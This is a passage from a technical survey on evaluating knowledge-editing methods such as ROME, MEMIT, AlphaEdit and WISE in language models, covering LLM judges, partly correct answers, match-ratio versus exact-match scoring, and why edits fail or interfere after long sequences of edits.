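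Some of that gap may come from a disagreement over rules. The paper's example of an incomplete answer lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", where the reference has "Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I". The question excludes Lady Jane Grey and asks for the other five, so "Edward", "Mary" and "Elizabeth" can each mean only one person. The answer is therefore correct under the rule for short forms above, and the judges were right to accept it. Written rules would settle such cases, but in this experiment only the best judges seemed to benefit from longer instructions. The weaker ones agreed less with people when they had more guidance.

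The judges in that study are now old. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, a newer judge agreed with human labels on 92.67 per cent of 300 answers. This is reassuring about the overall score, but less so about partial answers. If 600 of 1,000 answers were correct, 100 partial and 300 wrong, a judge that labelled every correct and wrong answer properly but marked two thirds of the partial ones as correct would still agree with people about 93 per cent of the time. Papers therefore need to report the judge's agreement with people separately for each label.

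A judge can only report partial answers if it has a label for them. The metric in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) has three scores: 0 for no match with the reference answer, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact match. The judge scores every answer twice, swapping the order of the reference and the model's answer the second time in case order affects the verdict. The metric then averages the two scores, so a 2 can mean either two partial matches or one exact match and one non-match. For sorting failures, it is better to keep both scores and send disagreements to a person.

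Ye and colleagues tested their six-point scale against human ratings of 100 outputs. For factual accuracy, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave an average score of 3.21, compared with 3.17 from people, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.884. This is the best evidence here that a current judge can score edited models on more than a yes-or-no basis. But the correlation probably depends a lot on the easy cases. In one of their experiments, with ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7 per cent of answers received the top score and 24.2 per cent received zero. If the 100 outputs had a similar spread, a judge could achieve a high correlation by reliably separating the top scores from the zeros, even if it was poor at scoring the partial answers, which fall in the remaining fifth or so.

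LLM judges also have trouble with hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that a Llama-3-70B judge accepted 93.6 per cent of correct answers when they were worded neutrally but only 80.0 per cent when they expressed doubt. So "It was probably Mark Twain" is more likely to be marked wrong than "Mark Twain", even though both name the right author.

For aliases, the closest evidence comes from work on deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) found almost perfect agreement between two people, but with some prompts the LLM judges' scores for true matches correlated at only 0.228 to 0.412 with the human scores. These low correlations are weak evidence of poor judging, because the people gave nearly all true matches a very high score, which left little variation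 to correlate with. Supplying a list of aliases is still a sensible precaution.

A practical first step is to mark an answer correct if it exactly matches the target or one of its aliases, which also prevents a judge from rejecting a verbatim answer. The judge then labels the remaining answers, using a prompt that contains the question, the target, its aliases, the old answer and the written rules. People should check every answer the judge labels partial, and a sample of those it labels correct, because a judge that is too lenient will label some partial answers correct.

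### Longer texts

A paragraph may state the new fact, contradict it two sentences later and introduce other errors along the way. In Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DocMEdit*, the model receives the introduction of a Wikipedia article as it stood in November 2023. After an edit with new facts, it has to write the version from November 2024. The researchers read 100 outputs for each combination of model and method and sorted the faulty ones into four types:

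| Type | Share of faulty outputs | Example | Label here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 78.4% | Adds a nickname for Ian David George that no supplied fact supports | None |
| Ignoring a fact update | 8.6% | Repeats the old text about a village and leaves out the new sentence about its district | Wrong |
| Unexpected style change | 7.7% | Rewords the definition of the middle class when there was nothing to update | None |
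| Misunderstanding facts | 5.3% | Describes Østfold county instead of saying that the municipality of Aremark is in it | Wrong |

Hallucinations and style changes, which account for 86.1 per cent of the faulty outputs, fall outside the three labels because they concern text that the edit should have left alone. They are closer to failures of locality. The other 13.9 per cent does not measure how often the new facts failed to appear, because each output was apparently counted under only one type, given that the four shares add up to 100. An output that invented a nickname and also ignored an update would appear once. Such overlaps are likely because each document has 2.78 new facts on average, and labelling each fact separately avoids the problem.

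The Østfold example shows another difficulty, because the output contains the target, "Østfold", but doesn't mention Aremark. A short answer needs only the target, since the question supplies the subject, but in a longer text the labeller has to check that the text links the target to the right subject.

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, found stranger examples of this. They asked edited models for one article about the subject of the edit and another about a closely related subject, such as the Eiffel Tower and the park beside it, and read 200 samples by hand. One edit changed the writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia. The model then described him as a cosplayer from Russia born in the 1980s, while the related article still described the original man. The edited answer would pass a substring search. Another edit placed Milan in Japan,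 and the article gradually turned into one about Tokyo.

The other failures in the 200 samples were of several kinds:

- **Disfluency.** Some outputs were repetitive or nonsensical. One used "Boston" as though it were a profession, and ROME and MEMIT sometimes caused the model to leave out the spaces between words.
- **Decaying names.** "Delon" became "Deloy" and then "Deloyg" in the course of one text.
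- **Contradiction.** One article credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple.
- **Changes that spread too far.** After an edit moved Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, the model made her teacher Polish as well.
- **Rejection.** GPT-4, which had received the new fact in its prompt, sometimes refused to accept it.

Rosati and colleagues picked the 20 samples with the lowest automatic ratings for each method and model, so these samples can't be used to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

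The iPod article counts as partial under the rule for rival answers. Two articles can also contradict each other. In one pair, Guimard was the cousin of the writer Benoîte Groult in the first article and her husband in the second. As with loss under paraphrase, a labeller can detect this only by comparing the two outputs.

The same study offers a workable way of labelling paragraphs. An annotator compares the paragraph with one claim at a time and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claims include the new fact and the old one. A paragraph that supports only the new fact is correct, one that supports both is partial, and one that supports only the old fact is wrong. A paragraph that supports neither is wrong if it gives some other false answer. If it never mentions the matter, it fails only if the prompt asked for the fact, as the prompts in this study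 did.

People agree less about paragraphs than about short answers. Krippendorff's α, another chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.63 to 0.65 for these claim labels but only 0.348 when volunteers rated whole passages on seven-point scales. That is a good reason to label claims instead. Automatic judges seem to have a similar problem. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that their verdicts differed more from human ones on TruthfulQA, where judging an answer takes more interpretation, than on TriviaQA, where answers are concise.

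Labels for short answers are also poor predictors of what a model will write at length. Rosati and colleagues compared the usual short-answer scores with their automatic ratings of whether an article reflected the edit, and found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.17. Correlations with the ratings for consistency, both with other facts and within the text, were close to zero. Noise in the ratings must account for some of this, because people agreed so little on the survey behind them, but noise alone is unlikely to explain such weak correlations.

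## Diagnosing partly correct answers

Once an answer has the label "partial", the next step is to find out which part of the target is missing and what the model wrote in its place. Partly correct answers take three main forms:

- **A missing ending.** The model begins the target but stops too soon, as in "Horacio" for "Horacio Coppola".
- **A correct start that runs into the old answer.** If the old answer was "Ernst Weber", this gives "Horacio Weber".
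- **A wrong start with correct later tokens.** This gives "Ernst Coppola".

An answer that leaves off the end of the target is sometimes still correct. "United States" for "United States of America" only shortens the name, so it is correct under the rule for short forms. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) gives the example of an edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami. A model that stopped after the first word would answer "Inter", the usual short name of a club in Milan, which is wrong even though it contains half the target. "BC Jean" for "BC Jean and Toby Gad" falls between these cases because it names one of the song's writers and omits the other.

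An answer that is missing its beginning can also be either harmless or seriously wrong. "Coppola" for "Horacio Coppola" still identifies Grete Stern's husband, but "Republic of the Congo" for "Democratic Republic of the Congo" names a neighboring country.

A correct start that runs into the old answer nearly always changes the fact. "Horacio Weber" doesn't identify a particular person, and "United States of America, Portugal", which Li and colleagues got for Fernando Santos's citizenship, names two countries. A wrong start usually changes the fact too. In Park and Jo's example, the tokenizer splits "trance" into "tr" and "ance", and the edited model wrote "dance" in one case and "trit" in another. Each output keeps one of the two tokens, but neither refers to trance music.

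That model was a masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so it can produce "ance" before the first token. A left-to-right model produces the later tokens after its own wrong start, so correct later tokens should be less common.

### Match ratio and exact match

Let y₁ to y_L be the tokens of the target and t₁ to t_L the tokens in the same positions of the model's answer. The two usual scores are:

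- **Match ratio** = (number of positions j where tⱼ = yⱼ) / L
- **Exact match** = 1 if the whole answer equals the target, otherwise 0

If each name is one token, "Horacio Weber" has a match ratio of 0.5 and an exact match of 0. Studies average these scores over many edits, and the two averages can differ widely. Suppose a target has five tokens and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The average match ratio is 0.95, but the whole answer is right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). To get 95 per cent of answers entirely right, the model would need to get each token right about 99 per cent of the time.

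Token errors tend to occur together in the same answers rather than independently, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. "Coppola", for example, is much more likely after "Horacio" than after "Ernst". With five-token targets and a match ratio of 0.95, exact match can be anywhere from 0.75, if every faulty answer has a single wrong token, to 0.95, if every faulty answer is wrong in all five places. Multiplying the token accuracies gives about 0.77, which is close to the bottom of that range, so this estimate will usually make a method look worse than it is.

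Yang and colleagues measured the gap in their QAEdit experiment on Llama-3-8b. They had the model generate freely from the bare question and cut the output at the target's length. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the average match ratio of the answers that were not exact matches. Since every exact match has a match ratio of 1, this average is (M − E) / (1 − E), where M is the overall match ratio and E is the exact-match score.

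| Method | Match ratio | Judge | Exact match | Match ratio of answers that fail exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| ROME | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.66 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.886 | 0.860 | 0.49 |
| GRACE | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.900 | 0.96 |
| WISE | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.646 | 0.34 |

WISE scores 0.765 by match ratio, 0.700 from the judge and 0.646 by exact match. About 35 per cent of its answers fail exact match, and these have on average a third of the target's tokens in the right place. They could each be about a third right, or they could be a mix of near misses and wholly wrong answers, so testers should record the match ratio of every answer to tell which.

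The judge's score roughly indicates how many of these answers matter. Assuming the judge accepted every exact match, it also accepted about half of the ROME answers that failed exact match, but only about 15 per cent of the WISE ones. ROME's inexact answers were apparently harmless variants more often than WISE's were. Judges tend to accept incomplete answers, so both shares may be too high.

Changing the prompt can also make failed answers match the target less closely. With a short instruction before the question, ROME scores 0.851 by match ratio and 0.783 by exact match, so its failed answers have an average match ratio of 0.31, down from 0.66.

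### How one wrong token leads to others

The probability that a model gives to a whole target is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

When the model always picks the most probable token, the edit has to make the target's token the most probable one at every position. At the first position, the main rival is usually the start of the old answer. If the model outputs "Ernst", it then continues a text that says Grete Stern married Ernst, and the associations from its original training favour "Weber". If it outputs "Horacio", the first token is correct, but "Weber" may still be a strong candidate for the next word because the question itself makes it more probable. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that partial replacement, often with fragments of the old answer, was the main type of error.

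The way an edit is trained can leave one token of the target less probable than the rest. *KLOD* (2026), which presents a fine-tuning method of the same name, compares two rules for deciding when the target is probable enough. One applies a threshold to the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities. With a threshold of 0.85, a five-token target can pass if four tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth only 0.47. A fragment of the old answer with a probability of 0.5 would then displace the fifth token, causing a partial-token error. KLOD's own rule applies the threshold to each token separately, so training continues on the weak token after the others have reached 0.85. Any token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable, at least when the model has the correct text before it.

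Comparing free generation with teacher forcing shows how far an early error spreads. When Yang and colleagues compared the two on prompts with an instruction, the match ratio fell from 0.838 under teacher forcing to 0.592 under free generation for WISE, from 0.930 to 0.851 for ROME, and from 0.412 to 0.036 for GRACE. The model edited with GRACE could produce nearly all of its correct tokens only when the tester supplied the tokens before them.

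### What happens after the first token

In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's old behaviour remains after the first token of its output has changed. They were developing a way to undo chosen edits and wanted to know whether restoring the original first token would bring back the rest of the original output.

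The researchers compared edited models with the originals on CounterFact. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, the two models never chose the same first token. The researchers then made the edited model start with the original model's first token and compared the outputs, up to ten tokens long. The models agreed on 54.1 per cent of the continuation. Across four editing methods and three models, agreement was between 0 and 7 per cent on the first token and between 36.7 and 57.3 per cent on the continuation.

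The zero for the first token is expected of a working edit, because CounterFact's targets are false statements that differ from the old answers. The figure for the continuation is more informative because it suggests that ROME mainly changes how the model begins and leaves it able to produce much of the old output. If the model still produces the old first token, perhaps because the prompt has changed a little, it is likely to continue much as it did before the edit.

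The result is weaker evidence about names that span several tokens. Park and Jo found that 98 per cent of CounterFact's targets are a single token with the Llama-3 tokenizer, and the old answers are probably similar, so most of the ten tokens would come after the answer. For example, the original Llama-3-8B completes a prompt about the language of the song "Du gamla, du fria" with "Swedish. It is a North Germanic language spoken". Once the edited model has "Swedish", agreement on the next sentence is little evidence of whether it could finish a longer name.

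Jiang, Chen and colleagues also give no baseline for how often the two continuations would agree without the forced token. Two models with nearly identical weights will share some common phrases on any topic. The spread is wide, at ±17.87 points for ROME on Llama-3-8B.

Above all, the experiment forces the model to start with the old answer. Explaining an answer like "Horacio Weber" requires the opposite experiment, which starts the model on the new answer and counts how often it switches back to the old one.

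### Do longer targets fail more often?

CounterFact is little help in diagnosing partly correct answers, because its one-token targets cannot be partly matched. ZsRE is more useful. In a subset of 382 ZsRE facts, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports targets of 1 to 16 tokens, with a median of 3. Only 49 are a single token.

Park and Jo tested length directly. They took facts from KAMEL, a collection based on Wikidata whose answers vary widely in length, and chose 200 facts for each target length from one to four tokens. They edited two ordinary models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with MEMIT or a version of it adapted to diffusion. These are the success rates on the edited wording:

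| Tokens in target | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

In the ordinary models, longer targets fail only slightly more often. Llama-3's results are close to what we would expect if each token had a 3 per cent chance of being wrong when all the tokens before it were right, since 0.97⁴ is about 0.89. A longer target gives the model more chances to make its first mistake, and there is no sign here that later tokens are harder than earlier ones. The test is lenient, though, because Park and Jo fix the length of the output in advance and look for the target anywhere in it, so the model never has to stop by itself.

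The diffusion models do far worse, and Park and Jo trace most of the difference to a mismatch between how the edit is trained and how the model generates answers. Their adapted MEMIT trains the edit with every position of the answer blank, but in use the model fills in one position at a time, predicting each next token from a partly completed answer. To test this, they took cases in which LLaDA predicted every target token correctly from the blanks, then filled in the correct first token. At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33 to 53 per cent of these cases. When they included partly completed answers in the training, success on four-token targets rose from 0.27 to 0.73 in LLaDA and from 0.34 to 0.80 in Dream.

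Many of LLaDA's failed answers were partly correct. When the target was two to four tokens long, 60 to 74 per cent of failed answers had at least one target token in the correct position. Counting partly correct answers together with fully correct ones can therefore make these edits look much more successful than they are. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, grade QAEdit answers as exact, partial or wrong, but their main figure is the share of answers that became "at least partially correct" after editing, which was 32.5 per cent in LLaDA and 44.6 per cent in Dream.

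An ordinary model avoids this mismatch until its first wrong token, because most methods train the edit with the correct earlier tokens in place.

For targets of the lengths found in ordinary facts, a good method can remove the effect of length altogether. KLOD reached 100 per cent reliability on 500 ZsRE edits, so it had no failures at any length. Even if that score was measured with teacher forcing, a perfect score means that free generation begins with the whole target.

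*AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used much longer targets, including paragraphs, computer code and mathematical derivations of up to 458 tokens. It found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit deteriorated sharply once targets exceeded 30 tokens. Methods such as MEMIT change the hidden state of a single token in the prompt and rely on that change to steer the whole answer, but the paper argues that the change's influence fades with distance.

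Their remedy, also called AnyEdit, splits the target into chunks of 40 or 50 tokens. It edits one hidden state per chunk, so that the question and the earlier chunks lead the model to produce the next one. They tested it on UnKEBench, a set of 1,000 paragraph-length texts containing false information, and scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 23.67 out of 100 before editing, 30.49 after editing with MEMIT and 92.96 after editing with AnyEdit.

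UnKE's score suggests that a single hidden state can carry a long answer. Like MEMIT, UnKE without chunks edits only one, but it scores 93.33. Adding chunks raises that to 99.68. UnKE differs from MEMIT in using the question's last token instead of the subject's, and in adjusting a whole layer instead of one matrix in each of several layers. Those choices probably account for more of MEMIT's failure than the number of edited states does.

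A decline in accuracy with length does not by itself show that an edit's influence fades over the course of an answer. If every token had the same 3 per cent risk of error, only 40 per cent of 30-token targets and 5 per cent of 100-token targets would be entirely correct. Most facts in the usual test sets have far fewer than 30 tokens, so fading can hardly explain why a model gets half of a two-word name wrong.

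In a long answer, an edited model can start correctly and then drift from the target. One UnKEBench target begins with the statement that John Mayne is a journalist who has worked in the field "for over a decade". The model edited with UnKE reproduces the sentence up to that phrase but then writes "for several years". In a mathematical example, the target derives log_y(x⁴) from log_x(y³) = 2 and ends with 3/8, which is wrong. The model edited with AlphaEdit repeats the target's step y³ = x² but then departs from the target and arrives at 6, the correct value. That edit fails completely on factual content, even though the answer shares wording with the target.

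### Incomplete edit or artefact?

Some partial scores come from the tokenizer or the scoring rather than the edit. Five checks distinguish these scores from those caused by the edit, and the first four need only the saved outputs.

1. **Compare text as well as tokens.** Many tokenizers have different tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, so a correct word can count as a mismatch. If the decoded text equals the target once spaces and capitals are ignored, the edit has worked. The tester should also look for the target elsewhere in the output, because one extra word at the start moves every later token out of position.

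2. **See whether the scores are compatible.** One wrong token in a target of L tokens costs 1/L of the match ratio. In the table from Yang and colleagues, 10 per cent of GRACE's answers fail exact match, but its match ratio is only 0.004 below perfect. Both figures can be right only if the failed answers had targets of about 25 tokens or more, which is implausible for a test set of short answers. More likely, the two scores did not compare quite the same text. The judge accepted 99.2 per cent of these answers, so the exact-match score is probably the misleading one.

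3. **Ask whether the surviving piece means anything.** "Dance" has half of the tokens of "trance", but the shared piece is only a syllable. Words such as "of" and "and" also earn credit without saying anything about the fact. Counting whole words, and leaving out the commonest ones, removes most of this false credit.

4. **Score the old answer against the target.** If an edit changes a birthplace from New York to New Orleans, the old answer already has a match ratio of 0.5 when each word is one token. An edited model that still says "New York" gets the same score, although the edit has done nothing. Only overlap beyond that of the old answer is evidence of an effect.

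5. **Supply the start of the target and let the model continue.** Given the question and "Horacio", the edited model might write "Coppola". If it does, and its own answer was "Ernst Weber", the edit is too weak at the first token but may have worked on the second. If it writes "Weber", the edit is incomplete at the second token as well. The unedited model needs the same test, because Horacio Coppola was a well-known photographer and the model may be able to finish his name without any edit.

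## Diagnosing wholly wrong answers

When an answer conveys nothing of the target, the kind of wrong answer is the first clue to the cause. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model could fail on it in four ways (these outputs are invented):

| Output | Kind of answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "French" | Old answer | The edit never took effect, or later edits undid it. |
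| "German" | Different plausible answer | The edit weakened the old answer without putting the target first, or another edit interfered. |
| "a comedy released in 1953" | Off-topic text | The model no longer connects the question with the right kind of answer, or an added memory supplied the wrong entry. |
| "the the the the" | Degenerate text | Editing has damaged the model's ability to write. |

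Repetition is the easiest of these to detect automatically. Meng and colleagues call it a common failure in model editing and measure it by the entropy of short word sequences. The entropy is zero if a text repeats one word and rises as the sequences become more varied, so fluent off-topic text also scores well. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 edits by ordinary fine-tuning lowered one model's average score from 544 to 505, which could reflect slightly more repetition everywhere or the collapse of a few outputs.

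### A test that false answers can pass

CounterFact's standard score can't tell the four outcomes apart, because it never looks at what the model writes. An edit passes if

P(target | prompt) > P(old answer | prompt)

Suppose that, after the Darrieux edit, the model gives "German" a probability of 0.60, "English" 0.10 and "French" 0.05. The edit passes because the target, "English", is more probable than the true answer, "French". But the model answers "German", which is neither.

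Comparing the target answer's probability before and after the edit helps diagnose the failure, though it doesn't show whether the model gives the right answer. If the target is "English" and its probability rose from 0.001 to 0.10, the edit had an effect but was too weak. If the probability hasn't moved, the edit did nothing.

A wrecked model can even score higher on this test than an unedited one. If a model's probabilities no longer depended on the question, the target would be more probable than the old answer about half the time. The unedited model in the study by Cai and colleagues passes on only 9.5 per cent of edited wordings and 11.2 per cent of paraphrases, but on 86.8 per cent of neighbouring facts, where the old answer should be more probable. Meng and colleagues combine the three rates with a harmonic mean, which a single low rate pulls down sharply. The unedited model would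 score about 15, and the wrecked one about 50.

The test is still in use. *AlphaEdit* (2024) relies on it, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses the combined score to decide when a model has collapsed during a long run of edits. Cai and colleagues make the same comparison, but they average the log-probability over an answer's tokens so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. A success rate near 100 per cent on CounterFact in these papers therefore can't be compared with a rate from free generation.

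### Finding out when the edit failed

An old answer from a model with a thousand edits doesn't reveal whether the edit failed at once or worked for a while. Three tests can usually settle this:

1. Apply the edit alone to a fresh copy of the model and ask the question.
2. In the copy that receives all the edits, ask the question right after its edit and again after later ones.
3. Ask that copy unrelated questions whose answers the tester saved before editing, and give it a task that needs none of the edited facts, such as arithmetic.

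| Alone | In the run, right after the edit | In the run, later | Unrelated answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly unchanged | The edit never took. |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Mostly unchanged | Later edits overwrote it. |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Widely changed | Earlier edits had already damaged the model. |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Widely changed | General damage, possibly with overwriting. |

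Reapplying the lost edit at the end of the run helps diagnose the case in the last row. If the edit succeeds this time, the model can still learn the fact, and overwriting becomes the better explanation.

Yang and colleagues ran a small version of the second test. They split 100 QAEdit questions into five batches of 20, edited Llama-3-8b with MEMIT one batch at a time, and retested every earlier batch after each new one. Reliability on the first batch started high but fell quickly as they made more edits. Later batches had lower reliability even right after they were edited, so the model was both forgetting old edits and becoming harder to edit.

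### Edits that never take

An edit that fails on a fresh copy can go wrong at two stages. ROME first searches for the new value (the layer output that should produce the target), then changes the weights. A tester can insert that value directly and ask the question. If the model answers correctly with the inserted value but not after the weight change, the search succeeded and the weight change failed.

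Both stages involve compromises. Meng and colleagues explain that the search penalizes changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a". This protects the model's general idea of the subject, but it could also keep the target from becoming the model's most likely answer. In the writing stage, ROME averages the subject's key over many short random texts that end in the subject's name, so the key in a real question may not match the average exactly.

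Some facts also seem harder to edit than others. In *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited answers to questions about recent news, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. With AlphaEdit on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, edits succeeded for 88 per cent of well-known subjects and 82 per cent of obscure ones. MEMIT's rates were 48 and 42 per cent. Answers to questions beginning with "which" were the hardest to edit, while answers to "why" questions were comparatively easy.

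Facts the model already knew were harder to edit than unknown ones, with AlphaEdit succeeding on 84 per cent of known facts and 88 per cent of unknown ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that an existing belief resists replacement. That sounds plausible, but the result is hard to interpret because they count a fact as known if the model could produce the target before the edit, and in that case there is no wrong belief to replace.

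All of these gaps are small compared with the difference between methods. On the same known facts, fine-tuning succeeded only 30 per cent of the time. So when an edit never works, it is better to try a different method before rewording the fact. Pan and colleagues also suggest applying AlphaEdit five times to the facts they expect to be difficult.

### After a thousand edits

Yang and colleagues provide the data for a rough diagnosis of whole methods, because they tested both single edits and runs of 1,000. These are their results for Llama-3-8b on QAEdit, under the realistic protocol:

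| Method | Reliability, single edits | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Locality, single edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.560 | 0.229 | 0.610 | 0.004 |
| ROME | 0.691 | 0.001 | 0.920 | 0.000 |
| MEMIT | 0.649 | 0.000 | 0.881 | 0.000 |
| GRACE | 0.018 | 0.022 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WISE | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.881 | 0.104 |

The two designs used different samples of questions, so small differences between their results mean little, but the large ones are easy to interpret. A single edit with ROME or MEMIT usually works and leaves most unrelated answers unchanged. After 1,000 edits, almost all the edited and unrelated answers are lost, so the damage is general. GRACE leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but its edits rarely affect the answer when the question comes with an instruction.

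A single FT-M edit changes 39 per cent of unrelated answers, and 1,000 edits change nearly all of them, but the model still gives more than a fifth of the target answers. FT-M does better on the other two models, and its average reliability over all three is 0.405. Yang and colleagues suggest that FT-M keeps working because it trains on the current state of the model at every step. MEND's editing network and the statistics that ROME and MEMIT use come from the original model, which the edited model resembles less and less as edits accumulate.

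Making the edits in larger batches doesn't solve the problem for either type of method. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once and FT-M did best when it made them one by one, but neither reached 30 per cent on Llama-3-8b.

He and colleagues found much the same with a broader benchmark. They tested twelve editing methods on three ordinary chat models and one reasoning model. Their questions came from ZsRE, a set of false Wikidata facts about popular subjects, and ELKEN, a collection of events that each involve several facts. The models generated their answers freely, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer meant the same as the target. In the main test, each method edited in a whole set of facts in sequence before any scoring.

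The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent, include these:

| Method | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE locality | Wikidata reliability | Wikidata locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.70 | 14.26 | 0.24 | 30.19 |
| ROME | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RECT | 5.76 | 0.00 | 1.55 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 2.84 | 10.30 | 0.36 | 29.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 8.38 | 30.51 | 1.33 |

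Most methods that change the weights end with reliability near zero, even RECT, which limits the size of the changes. AlphaEdit is the exception, with 69.49 per cent reliability on ZsRE. GRACE, which uses a separate codebook, kept 60.34 per cent on the edited wording.

He and colleagues define locality as agreement with the unedited model. By that definition, however, the unedited model should score 100 per cent, not 14.26, so its score must instead be accuracy against reference answers. AlphaEdit scored only 8.38 per cent, but that is a little over half of the unedited model's accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions. On the Wikidata set it kept less than a twentieth of the model's accuracy, and its reliability was also much lower. WISE shows almost no damage on the Wikidata set, so its failures there look like edits that never affected the answer.

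General damage also affects skills such as mathematics. In the same study, the unedited reasoning model averaged 53.47 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems. Ten ROME edits reduced this to 50.73 per cent, and a hundred reduced it to zero. With MEND, ten edits were enough to reduce it to zero. After a hundred AlphaEdit edits, the model still scored 53.12 per cent. A test with few edits can therefore miss a collapse that comes after more, so a method meant for hundreds of edits needs testing with hundreds.

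### How one edit disturbs another

ROME and MEMIT write many facts into the same weight matrices, and Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how these facts interfere. Suppose edit *i* has to change a layer's output for its own subject by δᵢ. If another subject has a similar key, part of that change leaks into its output as well. For an earlier edit *j*, the total disturbance is

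Δⱼ = Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, summed over all edits *i* made after *j*

The leak is

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the two subjects' keys and C records how keys vary together in ordinary text. If the keys are at right angles after a rescaling based on C, p is 0 and nothing leaks. If they coincide, p is 1 and the second subject receives the whole change.

The formula explains why early edits degrade most. In a run of 1,000 edits, leaks from the 999 later edits affect the first, while none affect the last. Leaks from all 1,000 affect the facts the model learned before editing.

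A layer can't avoid this by putting every fact's direction at right angles to all the others, because it has to represent more facts than it has dimensions. Its directions are only roughly at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. Hu and colleagues measured p between 128 CounterFact subjects in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They found leaks in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Within a family, larger models had weaker superposition.

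Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, which would be true if the leaks all pushed the same way. With p at 0.01 and edits of equal size, 1,000 later edits would then add up to ten times the change that one edit makes. But they also found that p averages about zero, so many leaks should cancel. If their directions were random, the total would be nearer a third of one edit's change (0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32). For a typical fact, the few subjects with very similar keys may matter more than the number of edits.

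One example from Hu and colleagues concerns the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of four models, the overlap p between the two is above 0.95. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer also makes the model give French as Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues attribute such overlaps to related knowledge, since both men were native Russian speakers. Spelling may be a simpler explanation. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" overlap completely in GPT-J's first layer, and the names in each pair end in the same characters. At the first layer, a model has done little to combine a name's last token with the ones before it. ROME usually edits a middle layer, where the names in each pair may be easier to tell apart, although Hu and colleagues found more superposition in later layers overall.

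A wrong answer that is also the target of another edit is a sign of interference between edits. Testers can look for this by searching the list of edits for every plausible wrong answer.

Leaks between facts don't explain why a model also gets worse at arithmetic or grammar. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the cause by splitting weight matrices into input-output mappings of different strengths. When they rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest mappings, which made up 5 per cent of the total strength, the model recovered about 63 per cent of its performance on a set of language tasks. Random changes harmed these strong mappings far more than changes of the same size harmed weak ones.

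The team then made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3 in 20 rounds. Editing success and language performance both held up for about ten rounds, then fell together and were close to zero by the twentieth. Over the same period, the strongest mappings turned away from their original directions.

A further experiment makes it less likely that this is a side effect of the collapse. The team's filter, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that would alter the strongest mappings. In one test, MEMIT deteriorated quickly without the filter, but with it still had 83.45 per cent efficacy on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama-3.

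If interference between edits causes the failures, early edits and edits to subjects with similar keys should fail first. If damage to the strongest mappings causes them, old edits, new edits and unrelated tasks should fail at about the same time. Plotting failures against each edit's place in the sequence should show which pattern dominates.

### Storing edits in separate places

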